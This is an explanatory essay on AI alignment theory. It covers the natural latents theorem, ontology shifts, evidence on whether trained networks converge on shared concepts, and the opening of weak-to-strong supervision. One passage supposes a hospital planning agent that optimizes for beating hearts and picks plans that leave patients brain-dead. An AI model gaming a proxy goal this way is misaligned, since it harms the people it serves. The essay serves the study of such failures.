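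The proof requires only that Alice's latent be redundant and that Bob's mediate. If both latents are natural, the proof also works in the other direction, so each latent determines the other, and the two differ only in how Alice and Bob label the values.

Wentworth and Lorell also prove a converse. Suppose Alice wants a guarantee that covers every mediating latent that Bob might use. One such latent is X₁ itself, because once you know X₁ there is nothing left in it for X₂ to tell you about. Bob may therefore use X₁, and then Alice's latent has to be computable from X₁ alone. He may equally well use X₂, so it has to be computable from X₂ alone. That is redundancy. Wentworth and Lorell assume from the start that Alice's latent mediates, so it must be a natural latent. (A reader of Wentworth and Lorell's post on the result pointed out that they really do need this assumption. Without it Alice's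 latent could be a constant, say the number 7, which translates into every model and is useless in all of them.)

In this setting, only natural latents are guaranteed to translate between two models. Other concepts may still translate, but this has to be checked for each pair of models.

### When the conditions hold only roughly

Real concepts are seldom perfectly redundant or perfect mediators, so the theorem would be of little use without a version that tolerates errors. Information theorists measure such errors in bits, where one bit is the uncertainty about a fair coin toss. Write H(Λ′ | Λ) for the uncertainty about Λ′ that remains on average once you know Λ, and I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) for the information that the two parts still share once you know Λ. Then

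H(Λ′ | Λ) ≤ I(X₁; X₂ | Λ) + H(Λ′ | X₁) + H(Λ′ | X₂).

The right-hand side is the mediation error plus a redundancy error for each part. When all three errors are zero, Λ determines Λ′ exactly. Wentworth and Lorell prove the result with diagrams, and *Stability of Natural Latents in Information Theoretic Terms* gives a proof in a few lines of algebra.

Wentworth and Lorell give the example of a coin whose bias is equally likely to be any value from 0 to 1. Carol flips it 1,000 times and notes the median, which is whichever side came up more often, then does the same with another 1,000 flips. The flips are independent given the bias, so the bias mediates between the batches without error. The median of the first batch is the redundant latent. Carol can compute it exactly from the first batch and nearly always guess it from the second, with an average remaining uncertainty of 0.058 bits. Some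 uncertainty about the median also remains once the bias is known. The general bound on it is about 0.12 bits, because that bound counts the larger redundancy error twice. The inequality above gives 0.058 bits, and the true value, calculated directly, is about 0.041 bits.

Nearly all of that uncertainty comes from coins that are almost fair. A batch of 1,000 flips determines the bias to within about 0.03, and only about 6% of the possible biases are that close to one half. For those coins, the median is nearly as likely to be heads as tails. If a coin's bias is 70% heads, the median is almost certainly heads.

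The median isn't a natural latent. If the median is heads, the bias could still be anywhere between one half and one, so each batch still gives information about the other. The median is in effect the bias rounded to two values. Rounding the bias more finely would account for more of what the batches share, but the rounded value would be harder to determine from a single batch.

### How common are natural latents?

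Exact natural latents are very rare. One exists only if some fact can be read from either part with certainty and the parts are otherwise unrelated. *Two Classical Answers to What Do Two Variables Share* (2026) shows that a little noise can break these conditions. If X₁ is a fair coin toss and X₂ is a copy of it, the toss itself is an exact natural latent. But if the copy is replaced with a fresh toss 1% of the time, every combination of X₁ and X₂ becomes possible, so no informative fact can be read from both with certainty, and the exact natural latent no longer exists. The two variables still share 0.955 bits of information, down from 1 bit. The approximate theorem still works well here, because someone who sees X₂ is uncertain about X₁ by only 0.045 bits.

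A sequel, *Approximate Natural Latents Have Exact Prices* (2026), examines how small the errors can get when the two parts follow a joint normal distribution. It uses a more lenient measure of redundancy error: how much information the second part adds about the latent once the first is known. If the latent mediates perfectly, this error approaches half a bit as the two parts become more alike, and is zero only when they are identical. The same figure appears in one of Wentworth and Lorell's examples, a biased die. Alice and Bob each see a long run of rolls, equal in length. Adding Bob's run to Alice's doubles her sample and halves the variance of her estimate, which gives her half a bit of information however long the runs are. If the latent may mediate imperfectly, leaving a little of the agreement between the parts unexplained, the two kinds of error can be balanced at about a fifth of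 a bit each.

The writer concludes that an AI's version of a shared concept will always differ a little from ours. For a quantity like temperature, this is little cause for alarm, because half a bit changes the width of an estimate by a factor of about 1.4, and the estimate may already be very narrow. In *Introduction*, the opening post of the series, the writer also grants that the real world is not even roughly normal in this sense.

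A longer-running doubt was whether Wentworth and Lorell had defined redundancy too strictly. A mirror that fogs up and skin that gets goose pimples both depend on the temperature of a room. Once you have seen the mirror, you learn almost nothing more about the temperature from your skin, but you still don't know it to the degree. The temperature is then a "stochastic" natural latent. You can read only a coarser fact from either sign, such as that the room is on the foggy side of some threshold. In *Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic Natural Latent* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell announced a proof that whenever a stochastic latent exists, so does one that can be read in this way, to within a comparable error. Jeremy Gillen and Alfred Harwood then found that one step of the proof was wrong, as Lorell reported in *Resampling Conserves Redundancy & Mediation (Approximately) Under the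 Jensen-Shannon Divergence* (2025). The translation theorem never relied on that step. A new proof followed in August 2026, in *Redux Stochastic Natural Latent Implies Deterministic*. The question matters for finding natural latents in data, where the stochastic kind is easier to test for.

### What an ontology shift does to the assumptions

De Blanc's corridor is the simplest ontology shift in the literature, but the theorem doesn't cover it. The theorem requires Alice and Bob to agree about their observations, and the corridor's two models predict different ones. If the agent starts at the left end and moves right three times, the four-cell model predicts that the sensor will read "right end", while the five-cell model predicts "neither end".

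Wentworth and Lorell need the two models to agree only about the chosen X₁ and X₂. They suggest that a scientist could use this to make concepts that survive into later theories, provided the old theory predicted two parts of the world correctly and the new one explains all the interactions between them. Yudkowsky's diamond maximizer, which has to replace indivisible atoms with nuclei and electrons in its model, seems to fit these conditions. Let X₁ be ordinary measurements, such as hardness and refraction, on one chip of a stone, and let X₂ be the same measurements on another chip. The old and new physics can agree about these. Either chip is enough to show that the stone is diamond, so a new model that explains why the chips behave alike must determine whether the stone is diamond. The old concept therefore has a counterpart in the new model, at least for stones like these. The measurements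 don't settle whether a crystal of some exotic carbon isotope should count as diamond, because the old physics had no isotopes and made no predictions about them.

The two models' predictions must still agree exactly, or very nearly. The theorem's bounds allow for errors in mediation and redundancy but not for differences in prediction. *Natural Latents Are Not Robust To Tiny Mixtures* (Wentworth and Lorell, 2024) had explained the problem a year earlier. Alice and Bob might both model a channel that takes in a million random bits and puts out a million bits. Alice is almost certain that the output copies the input, while Bob is almost certain that it is unrelated noise. Each gives the other's view a probability of 2⁻⁵⁰, or about one in a million billion. Alice's natural latent is the entire million-bit message, while Bob's is empty, because in his view the input and output have nothing in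 common. Both latents are natural to within about a billionth of a bit. Yet the two sets of predictions are only about 50 bits apart by the Kullback-Leibler divergence, the measure de Blanc used for his map φ. If Bob saw the first 50 bits of output match the input, he would think Alice's view as likely as his own.

One reader asked whether this was a defect. A short paper that reports a decisive experiment can change the concepts neuroscientists use to think about the brain, so a theory of concepts should allow a little evidence to have a large effect. That seems right, so the counterexample is itself an ontology shift. If Alice adopts Bob's view, a goal she had stated in terms of the message no longer refers to anything.

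Another reader doubted that two systems trained on similar data would ever differ as Alice and Bob do here. This is a reasonable defence of the theorem for present-day networks, but it is also a reason to be cautious about using them as stand-ins for self-improving agents. The theorem requires agreement about observations, which two networks trained on much the same data come closest to satisfying, but which fails when a self-improving agent discovers something important.

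Wentworth and Lorell have two partial repairs. The first is a procedure called resampling, which constructs a particular latent for any distribution. In the channel example, Alice's and Bob's versions of this latent differ by only about 100 bits, rather than a million, in what each value implies about the observations. Wentworth and Lorell later proved a general bound for such latents, which gets looser as the number of parts grows. The second repair, which they mention in the discussion of the 2025 result, is a version of the theory that uses the lengths of computer programs instead of probabilities and does tolerate approximate agreement. A reader of the 2024 post suggested that a sensible thinker torn between two accounts of the channel would keep a separate set of concepts for each rather than derive one set from the mixture. The old concept would then survive as part of a hypothesis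 that the agent has almost abandoned, which helps little if the agent's goal depends on that concept.

Alice and Bob also have to divide the world in the same way, because a concept can be natural under one division and not under another. The bias of a die is nearly a natural latent if the parts are the first 500 rolls and the last 500, but not if the parts are single rolls, because one roll gives very little information about the bias. This dependence on the division is relevant to an older dispute about the natural abstraction hypothesis, Wentworth's broader conjecture that many kinds of mind will settle on the same summaries of the world. *Abstractions are not Natural* rejects the conjecture and makes much the same argument as an earlier post, which held that natural abstractions depend on the observer. On this view, temperature and pressure are good summaries for creatures with our instruments,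 but a creature that could follow single molecules might have no use for them. The theorem is consistent with this objection, because the choice of X₁ and X₂ can depend on the observer. Dividing the world into distant regions of space is not arbitrary, since such regions affect each other only through what lies between them. But an agent that replaces its sensors may have no observations in common with its former self, and then the two would have nothing to divide in the same way.

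Nate Soares's *A rough and incomplete review of some of John Wentworth's research* credited Wentworth with good intuitions but was unimpressed by his technical ideas. The review predates the 2025 theorem, which is cleaner than the earlier work. Readers who went through the theorem's proof objected mainly to a diagram. The serious disagreement is about how much of what people care about falls within the theorem's scope.

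### Do human values qualify?

The theorem assumes a natural latent and doesn't show that every concept has one. Wentworth and Lorell, like Demski and Garrabrant, hold that the things people value are in their high-level models, and in *Why Care About Natural Latents?* they identify these things with latent variables in those models. If so, a value can survive an ontology shift only if its latents have counterparts in the new model, but this doesn't imply that the latents are natural. One reader of the 2025 post observed that people often care about things that typical sensors come nowhere near determining. A friend's sincerity is presumably an example, since no single conversation settles it.

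The tomatoes from the previous section show how a concept can lose the guarantee. For ordinary varieties, you can tell whether a tomato is ripe from either its colour or its taste, so a model that explains why colour and taste go together has to contain ripeness in some form. If we include varieties that stay green when ripe, the concept is no longer redundant across colour and taste, though it is just as useful to a cook. A different pair of observations, perhaps taste and firmness, might restore the guarantee. But we would have to find such a pair for each concept, and we seem unlikely to find one for fairness or dignity.

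Even for a natural latent, the theorem shows only that a translation exists. It doesn't limit how long the translation may be or how hard it is to find. For example, Bob might store an encrypted copy of X₁ as his latent. His latent would then mediate, and Alice's would be a function of it, but nobody could work out the function in a reasonable time without the key. Wentworth and Lorell say that two agents who want to communicate still have to do the hard work of discovering which words go with which latents. The experiments with networks add evidence about how simple a translation is and how easily it can be found. When Chen and colleagues carried a probe between two Pythia models with an affine map, they showed that the translation was simple enough to write down as a matrix and that ordinary fitting could find it.

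### Agents in name only

Wentworth and Lorell's agents, Alice and Bob, have beliefs about X₁ and X₂ and latents that explain those beliefs. They take no actions and have no utility function, and the proof would not change if Bob were a weather model. A network without goals can therefore stand in for an agent when the question is whether an old concept has a counterpart in a new model, provided the network meets the theorem's conditions.

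Many networks don't obviously meet these conditions. An image classifier doesn't assign probabilities to images, and its later layers discard most of what the left and right halves of a picture have in common, so we have no reason to expect its activations to mediate between the halves. A recurrent language model comes closer. It reads text one piece at a time, and its current activations are all it carries forward from what it has read to what it predicts. Under the model's own probability distribution, those activations therefore mediate between the past text and the future text. If its predictions match a human reader's, then any concept that the reader could recover from either half of a document should also be recoverable from the model's activations at the midpoint.

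That inference goes further than Wentworth and Lorell would like. When a reader of their post asked about applications to AI safety, the reply in the discussion was that anyone who tries to apply this work directly to large language models is probably very confused about language, agency and natural abstractions. They plan to work out a theory of agency first. The reply doesn't say where an argument like the one about recurrent models would go wrong, so it is more a warning than a refutation. Still, they don't offer the theorem as a justification for experiments on networks.

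The proof doesn't depend on agency, which also limits what the theorem can show about goals. Suppose Alice's utility function U scores the values of her latent, and g is the function that recovers her latent from Bob's. Then U∘g is a well-defined goal in Bob's terms, of the same form as de Blanc's U∘φ, but the theorem doesn't imply that Bob would pursue it. An agent that has just replaced its ontology could compute U∘g correctly and still pursue a different goal. Neither the theorem nor any experiment on a network without goals bears on whether it would.

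An agent's actions can also weaken the guarantee. The errors in the theorem are all averages over what Alice and Bob expect to observe. In Carol's case the average was small because almost fair coins are uncommon, so someone who only predicts will seldom meet one. An agent that chooses which coin to flip might choose an almost fair one every time, and then the bias would give it almost no information about the median. Similarly, the temperature of the gas is a natural latent because the gas has been left alone long enough to reach equilibrium. If the agent heats one end of the container, the chunks have different temperatures, and a goal stated in terms of "the temperature of the gas" no longer refers to a single number.

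## Do trained networks converge on the same concepts?

Wentworth and Lorell's theorem guarantees a translation for natural latents, but it leaves open whether real systems learn to use them. Wentworth's natural abstraction hypothesis is that they mostly do. It has three parts:

- The world abstracts well. Of everything there is to know about a chunk of the world, only a little matters far away. A star has an astronomical number of particles, but its planets' orbits depend on little more than its mass, position and velocity.
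- These small summaries are the concepts people use from day to day.
- A wide range of cognitive architectures come to use approximately the same summaries. This is abstraction convergence.

In *Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth argues that something like the first part must often hold, or science couldn't work the way it does. The third part doesn't follow from the first, because learners with different needs might ignore good summaries that are available to them. A reader of *Testing the Natural Abstraction Hypothesis*, Wentworth's plan for checking the idea, objected that languages, cultures and academic fields divide up the world differently even though human brains are nearly identical.

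Experiments on trained networks bear mostly on the third part. Huh, Cheung and colleagues (2024) argued in *The Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that networks with different data, objectives and even kinds of input are converging on one statistical model of reality. The name comes from Plato's allegory of prisoners in a cave who see only the shadows of real things. In the analogy, photographs and captions are the shadows, and the networks are supposed to be recovering the things that cast them.

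### Comparing two geometries

Researchers score the similarity of two networks by comparing relations between inputs. They run both networks on the same inputs, or on matching ones such as a photograph and its caption, and check whether inputs that lie close together in one network also lie close together in the other. Suppose two networks each place six things along a line:

| | Cat | Dog | Car | Van | Oak | Elm |
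|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network A | 0 | 1 | 10 | 11 | 20 | 21 |
| Network B | 10 | 11 | 0 | 1 | 20 | 21 |

The simplest measure is the mutual nearest-neighbour score. For each input, the researcher lists its k nearest neighbours in each network and finds the fraction that the two lists share, then averages this fraction over all inputs. Here, every item has the same nearest neighbour in both networks, such as the dog for the cat and the van for the car, so the score for k = 1 is 1.

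Centred kernel alignment, or CKA, compares whole geometries. Let X and Y be matrices of the two networks' activations, with one row per input and each column shifted so that its average is zero. Then

CKA = ‖XᵀY‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖),

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of the squared entries. The score is 1 when the layouts match apart from a rotation, a reflection or a uniform change of size. With one coordinate per network, as here, it reduces to the squared correlation, which is 0.25. Both networks have the same three groups, but A puts the trees next to the vehicles and B puts them next to the animals.

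Two networks can have a CKA below 1 even when a perfect translation between them exists. An affine map carried the four tomatoes from the earlier example between their two networks without error, yet the CKA on those tomatoes is only 0.80 because the new network's coordinates are skewed. A high score doesn't guarantee a translation either, since two networks can match on every tested input and still differ on the ripe green tomato. These scores measure how similarly networks organize the world, which is related to, but distinct from, whether a concept carries over.

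Huh and colleagues relied mainly on the neighbour score. Among 78 vision networks, those that did well on more tasks were more similar to one another. The team then compared vision networks with language models, using 1,024 images from Wikipedia and their captions. The better a language model was at predicting text, the more closely its layout of the captions matched a vision network's layout of the images. But the highest score was only about 0.16, meaning that an image and its caption shared, on average, fewer than two of their ten nearest neighbours. Chance would give about 0.1 shared neighbours. Huh and colleagues left open whether the gap from a perfect score was noise or real disagreement.

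### What calibration removes

Gröger, Wen and Brbić (2026) showed in *Revisiting the Platonic Representation Hypothesis* that some of the reported convergence comes from the way similarity is scored. According to EPFL's *Do AI systems learn the same view of the world?* (2026), they began by asking why two random networks that have never seen data should score as similar at all.

One reason is width, the number of activations in a layer. In a space with many more dimensions than there are inputs, random vectors are almost at right angles to one another, so each input resembles itself and hardly anything else. Any two wide random networks share this pattern, so CKA scores them as similar. If two networks of width d produce independent random noise, a short calculation gives an expected CKA of about d/(d + n) on n inputs. With 1,024 inputs, that is 0.16 for a width of 192 and 0.89 for a width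 of 8,192, which is roughly the range of widths in the study. Real activations spread over fewer directions than noise does, so the inflation is usually smaller, but it is still larger for wider networks. Width barely affects the neighbour score, which by chance averages k/(n − 1), about 0.01 here.

The other reason is that deeper networks have more pairs of layers. Researchers seldom know which layers to compare, so they try every pair and report the best score. A 12-layer network and a 24-layer network give 288 pairs. If the second network has 80 layers, there are 960 pairs, and the best score tends to be higher just by chance.

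The remedy is to measure how high the score would go by luck. Gröger and colleagues shuffle the captions so that they no longer match the images, apply the same shuffle to every layer, and search again for the best layer pair. After a few hundred shuffles they have a threshold that luck exceeds only 5% of the time. The calibrated score is

(observed − threshold) / (1 − threshold),

or zero if the observed score falls below the threshold. For example, a CKA of 0.60 with a threshold of 0.50 becomes 0.20, while a neighbour score of 0.16 with a threshold of 0.02 becomes 0.14.

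They applied this calibration to 204 pairs of vision and language models, using the 2024 images and captions. CKA's correlation with the language model's capability fell from 0.86 to 0.45, and the calibrated CKA scores showed no systematic increase with model size. For Procrustes distance, another measure of whole geometry, the correlation fell from 0.89 to 0.39. For the neighbour score, it stayed near 0.85. Even among close neighbours, the exact distances didn't agree.

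Gröger and colleagues therefore propose the Aristotelian representation hypothesis, which says that networks converge on which inputs they represent as neighbours. The Platonic hypothesis implies this weaker claim, because two networks with the same geometry must also have the same neighbours. They also note that nobody has a true measure of similarity to check any of these scores against.

### Which relations agree?

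The neighbour score is local and ignores exact distances, while CKA is global and depends on them. *What Converges in the Platonic Representation Hypothesis?* (You, Jang and colleagues, 2026) pointed out in September that Gröger and colleagues had therefore changed two things at once. It retested the 204 pairs with a global score that ignores exact distances. For each network, this score joins all the inputs into the tree with the shortest total length, then counts the links that two networks' trees share. In the six-item example, the trees share three of five links, for a score of 0.6. After calibration, all 204 pairs shared more links than chance would explain, and larger models generally shared more.

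To account for distances again, they gave a shared link less credit the more the two networks differed on its length. At one setting, a link whose length differed by 10% received 39% of full credit. The neighbour score then fell to 39% of its original level and the tree score to 35%. With a tenfold stricter rule, both fell below 6%. The scores had to fall, because a stricter rule can only reduce credit. But the advantage of larger models also faded, which does not follow from the rule alone.

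You et al. conclude that relations converge both locally and globally, and that distances converge much less at either scale. The conclusion about distances is better supported than the one about relations. The global score is based on a shortest tree, which always links each input to its nearest neighbour, so at least half of the tree's links are between nearest neighbours. It is therefore unsurprising that the tree score and the neighbour score rose and fell together across the 204 pairs, with a rank correlation of 0.968.

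With only 1,024 images, a nearest neighbour may also not be very similar. *Back into Plato's Cave* (Koepke, Zverev and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of a photograph of a car. In a small collection, both kinds of network may pick the same other car because nothing else is closer. In a large collection, the vision network picks a car in the same pose and the language model picks a caption about the same model of car, so their choices no longer match, although both are sensible.

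Koepke and colleagues enlarged the collection from 1,024 items to 15 million. With k = 10, the score for one vision network and one language model fell from 0.135 to 0.008, which is about one shared neighbour for every twelve images. Scores for pairs of vision networks and pairs of language models fell far less. The score for images and text stayed stable only when k was kept at 1% of the collection. At 15 million items, that is 150,000 neighbours, which is more like a category than a neighbourhood. Ten out of 1,024 is also about 1%, so they think the agreement that Gröger and colleagues call local is really agreement about broad categories.

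The gap may exist because short captions leave out most of what a photograph shows. Koepke and colleagues tested this with detailed captions for ImageNet photographs. Longer captions raised agreement between images and text, but only up to 100 to 250 words. This agreement reached 83 to 92% of the agreement between vision networks when measured by CKA, which mostly reflects the few strongest directions of variation. It reached only 51 to 58% on a score that compares the full ranking of similarities. Networks of the same kind ordered the fine detail consistently, so it wasn't noise.

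They also checked whether Huh and colleagues' trend had continued, using 55 language models. When they measured strength by tests of reasoning and knowledge, agreement with vision networks levelled off, and models stronger than any in the original study agreed less than the trend predicted. The trend partly continued when they used tests closer to plain text prediction.

Broad agreement between networks' concepts may be enough to state a goal but not to pursue it. An agent that makes diamonds first needs a category of diamonds. After that, it mostly has to choose between things inside the category or on its edge, where vision and language networks agree least.

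### Language models and brains

The evidence about networks that take the same kind of input is mixed. Koepke and colleagues found that six language models from different families ranked captions within a category almost identically, with correlations of 0.94 to 0.98. A small, informal test of models with 1 to 3 billion parameters, using a version of CKA that corrects for inflated scores, suggests much weaker agreement between families. Two Llama models scored 0.91 at their best pair of layers, but no pair from different families scored above about 0.22, which was still more than chance.

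The tester then fitted linear maps to general text and used them to carry probes from one model to another. Between the two Llama models, a probe for sports news was 97% accurate after transfer, close to the 98.6% of a probe trained directly on the receiving model. Between a Gemma model and a Qwen model, accuracy was 71%. A probe for positive or negative sentiment did little better than guessing. This test used different texts and scores from those of Koepke and colleagues, so the two sets of findings don't directly contradict each other. But most of the language-model transfers described earlier stayed within one family, and this test gives some reason to think that contributed to their success. It can't fully explain it, because vec2vec translated between embedding models from different families.

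Human brains are a more interesting comparison because they belong to agents. *Alignment between Brains and AI* (2025) compares 630 networks, 36 of them language models and the rest vision models, with brain scans of people looking at photographs. The better a network performed, the more closely it matched the scans, with a correlation of 0.89 for language models and 0.53 for vision models. The study measured similarity with CKA, so network width may account for some of this correlation. Gröger and colleagues found a figure close to 0.89 in their own work, 0.86, which calibration cut roughly in half.

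*Alignment between Brains and AI* also finds that networks come to resemble brains early in training, before they become good at their tasks. This is harder to dismiss as an effect of a network's width or depth, since neither changes during training. Still, the people in the scanner were looking at pictures, not acting on them, and the language models were responding to captions of the same pictures. The study is evidence that an agent's brain and a passive network can organize a scene similarly, but it doesn't address how either would represent a goal.

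### Does the world fix the concepts?

Huh and colleagues suggest three pressures that push networks towards similar representations. The more tasks a network has to solve, the fewer representations will work. A larger network is more likely to find the best representation if there is one. Deep networks also favour simple solutions, so large networks don't each learn a different complicated solution that also fits the data.

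"The Platonic Representation Hypothesis" also proves that certain learners must agree in an idealized world. The world is a sequence of events, and each sensor turns each event into a distinct observation. The learner trains on pairs of observations and has to tell pairs that occurred close together from random pairs. It does this best when the similarity it assigns to two observations equals, up to a constant, the logarithm of how much more often they occur together than chance would predict. Suppose lightning and thunder each occur in 1% of moments, and occur together in 0.8%. Chance would predict 0.01%, so the ratio is 80 and the similarity, ignoring the constant, is log 80, or about 4.4. The frequencies are the same whether a learner gets pictures of these events or words for them, so both kinds of learner arrive at the same similarities.

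Huh and colleagues partly tested this idea on real data, using colours. They recovered roughly the same layout of colours from how often colours occur together in images as from how colour words occur together in text, and both layouts resembled human perception. But the proof holds only if events and observations match one to one, and real sensors lose information. Huh and colleagues concede that no photograph conveys "I believe in the freedom of speech". The network that recorded a tomato's colour but not its ripeness also fails to meet this condition.

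The best evidence that agreement extends beyond everyday objects comes from scientific models. In *Universally Converging Representations of Matter Across Scientific Foundation Models*, Edamadaka, Yang and colleagues (2025) compared 59 models of molecules, materials and proteins. Some receive a molecule as a string of characters, and others receive the positions of its atoms. Their layouts of small molecules agreed more closely than the layouts of vision and language models had in the 2024 study. Models that predicted the energies of materials more accurately had layouts more similar to the best model's.

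Two of their other results are less encouraging. First, training data affected the layouts more than architecture did. For example, a MACE model trained on small molecules had a very different layout from a nearly identical one trained on materials. Second, on structures very different from those in training, nearly all the models produced representations that carried little information. By measures of overall geometry, the models' representations were more similar on these structures than on familiar ones. Networks can therefore have similar representations because they all fail to capture the same information. This matters for ontology shifts because an agent going through one is likely to be encountering inputs that its old model handles badly.

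### Convergence as in sharks and dolphins

The convergent abstraction hypothesis, which dates from May 2026, explains the same agreement differently, by analogy with convergent evolution. Sharks and dolphins had very different ancestors but have similar bodies because both have to move quickly through water. The similarity also depends on both having a backbone. Squid hunt in the same water but have no backbone, and they look nothing like sharks or dolphins.

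On this hypothesis, learners come to share concepts when they have similar data, similar pressures and a limited range of solutions. Some pressures are nearly universal. An apple has something like 10²⁵ microscopic degrees of freedom, so any learner saves enormous effort by treating it as one object with a position and a velocity. Proponents expect even aliens to have concepts of objects, arithmetic and geometry, but to have concepts of money and promises only if they studied people or learned from human data.

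Most of the evidence for natural abstractions fits this hypothesis equally well, since both predict that similar networks learn similar concepts. Their predictions differ when the learner changes.

The main example in its favour is the ordinary image classifier. Its concept of an apple seems to match ours, because it labels photographs of apples correctly. But an adversary can find a barely noticeable change to an apple photograph that makes the classifier label it a toaster with high confidence. Even without an adversary, searching for the image that the classifier rates as most apple-like produces one that people wouldn't recognize as an apple. The two concepts match on natural photographs but diverge under optimization, much as the transferred ripeness score worked on ordinary tomatoes but would have led an agent to red plastic balls.

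Fort and colleagues made an image classifier much harder to fool by changing its architecture. They gave it several copies of each image at different resolutions and required its answer to stay consistent across them. The changes that still fooled it made sense to people. A search for changes that would turn a cloud into a mountain drew a dark outline and left the white areas as snow. To turn an elephant into a dinosaur, the search made the elephant green and added spikes. Supporters of the convergent abstraction hypothesis conclude that training on internet images produces human-like concepts only if the architecture also includes a constraint of this kind.

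A defender of natural abstractions can reply that objects do keep their identity when seen from further away, so Fort and colleagues only helped the classifiers learn a fact they had missed. *Scale-Invariance Drives Convergence in AI and Brain Representations* (2025) gives this some support. It compares 60 vision models and links representations that depend less on scale to a closer match with brain scans. The reply is reasonable, but it makes the hypothesis harder to use, because ordinary training on a very large number of photographs hadn't taught the classifiers this fact, and their accuracy on natural images didn't reveal the gap.

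*Abstractions are not Natural* raises a similar worry with two systems that have the same goals and differ only in their cameras, one colour and one black and white. If the black-and-white system never forms a concept of blue, few people would count that against natural abstractions, because its camera explains the difference. But if we can excuse every disagreement this way, by pointing to a difference in sensors, data or architecture, then the claim that many different minds converge is little help in predicting the concepts of a mind that differs in all three.

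The dispute is partly about what a concept is. One reader of the case for convergent abstractions argued that a concept is a cluster of similar things, and that similarity depends on the coordinates. For example, colours that are close together in red, green and blue values can be far apart in hue, saturation and lightness. On this view, natural concepts require a naturally correct set of coordinates. Another reader replied with a scatter of dots drawn from two sources and then warped until no clusters were visible. The two sources could still be recovered statistically, so the concept didn't depend on visible clusters. Natural latents don't depend on them either, since any reversible change of coordinates within each part of the data leaves these latents intact. CKA and neighbour scores do depend on distances, so low scores are weaker evidence against natural abstractions than they appear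 to be.

### Human instruments, human scales

A further objection is that nearly all this agreement could come from people's influence on the training data. Cameras record roughly the light that human eyes can see. People choose what to photograph, then describe it in words that suit human needs. Vision networks and language models learn from these photographs and descriptions, so they would have much in common even if other minds had no use for our categories.

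The obvious reply is to add more kinds of data, such as satellite images, medical scans and protein structures, until only the world could explain the agreement. Critics answer that people also designed the instruments that collect these data and chose where to point them. They also doubt that physics has a single set of concepts for learners to find. Ray optics treats light as straight lines and predicts infinite brightness where the lines bunch together. Wave optics predicts a finite brightness there, with a pattern of fringes that ray optics can't describe. Wave optics doesn't turn smoothly into ray optics as the wavelength shrinks. On this view, each scale has its own concepts, and training on data from more scales might produce a patchwork of different concepts for different scales.

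Wentworth answers that some summaries don't depend on the observer. After a short time, the energy, volume and number of particles of an isolated gas contain everything that any observer, human or alien, could use to predict its motion. Critics reply that even a gas has no definite entropy until somebody chooses which microscopic states to group together. This is true of entropy, but it doesn't show that an observer who grouped the states differently could predict the gas's motion without using its energy. The scientific models are also a partial answer, because atoms are well outside everyday experience. But people selected the structures, and much of the training data came from simulations based on human theories.

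*The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) accepts that networks share a structure of meanings and rejects only the Platonic account of it. It argues that reality isn't a representation, so representations can't converge to it. For experiments on today's networks, a shared structure is equally useful whether it comes from the world or from the human record, as long as both networks draw on the same source. The source would matter if a self-improving agent built its own instruments and learned mainly from them.

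### Extrapolating to a very different learner

If the world determines which concepts networks learn, experiments on narrow networks would understate how far agents' concepts converge. A more capable learner has more tasks to solve and more capacity to solve them, so its concepts should be closer to the common endpoint than those of any network in these experiments. However, Huh and colleagues' argument covers only systems that have to do well at many tasks. They expect special-purpose systems to take shortcuts that may have little to do with reality. Narrow networks are attractive as stand-ins because they are special-purpose, so the argument that would justify extrapolating from them to agents does not cover them.

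Huh and colleagues also report that robotics, unlike vision and language, has no standard way to represent the state of the world. *Platonic Representation Hypothesis on World Models* (2026) states that convergence is largely unexplored among models that predict the effects of actions. These models are much closer than classifiers to what an agent needs.

If networks converge mainly on broad categories, as Koepke and colleagues found for images and text, a very different learner would probably have some counterpart to "animal" or "vehicle". We would have much less reason to expect it to draw the boundary in the same place, or to agree on which of two borderline cases is the better example. An experimenter could test this by checking a transferred value on close calls within a category instead of on easy contrasts between categories.

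Under the convergent abstraction hypothesis, a result from a network experiment would carry over to an agent to the extent that the agent keeps the data, pressures and architecture that produced it. A self-improving agent might change all three. Network experiments, such as the one with the multi-resolution classifier, could still be useful because researchers can vary one condition at a time and see which concepts depend on it.

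Convergence matters most for moral concepts. Some people think that language models have learned a general concept of goodness from human writing. If that concept is natural, a more powerful learner should find it too. If it is only convergent, it may match ours in nearly every case anyone has thought to check, but diverge from it once a system optimizes for it, as the concept of an apple did. One reader suggested that human morality is an adaptation to life as a social primate, so intelligent creatures with the social life of ants might have no equivalent. Another replied that this confuses concepts with motives, since people understand both selfishness and altruism without being wholly selfish or wholly altruistic.

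## Does a larger capability gap change the problem?

The value transfers between language models described earlier crossed at most a ninefold difference in size, while a self-improving agent could become far more capable than the system in which someone first stated its goal. A larger gap may change the kind of problem as well as make translation less accurate. If it only reduced accuracy, experimenters could measure how fast accuracy falls and extrapolate.

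A more capable system usually distinguishes some cases that a weaker one treated as the same. Medicine offers a small example. For most of history, a person's heart and brain stopped working within minutes of each other, so nobody had to decide which of the two mattered for being alive. Ventilators then let a patient's heart keep beating after the brain had permanently stopped. The old concept of being alive didn't settle whether such a patient was alive, so doctors and lawmakers had to decide.

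In de Blanc's terms, suppose an old state s splits into two new states, s₁ and s₂. A map φ that sends both to s gives each the score U(s). The utility function is still well defined, but the agent is indifferent between s₁ and s₂ because the old model couldn't tell them apart, not because its designers wanted it to be. More labels from the old system won't help, since it labels s₁ and s₂ the same way. The tomatoes had the reverse problem, because there the new network merged two cases that the old one had kept apart.

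Such cases may be rare until an agent searches for high scores. Suppose a hospital's planning system maximizes the number of patients whose hearts are beating. One plan in a thousand keeps hearts beating with machines but leaves the patients brain-dead, and these plans score slightly higher than any real cure because machines are reliable. If the system picks the best of 10 random plans, it chooses a bad one about 1% of the time. With the same goal, the figure rises to 63% for 1,000 plans and over 99.9% for 10,000.

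### Weak supervisors and strong students

In *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023) studied what will happen when people have to supervise models more capable than themselves, using a weak model in place of the people. They fine-tuned a small model on correct answers to a task and had it label new examples. Then they fine-tuned a large model, the student, on those labels, including the mistakes. They also fine-tuned another copy of the large model on correct answers to get a performance ceiling for comparison. Their language models spanned seven orders of magnitude in training compute.

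They measured success by the performance gap recovered, or PGR:

PGR = (student − supervisor) / (ceiling − supervisor).

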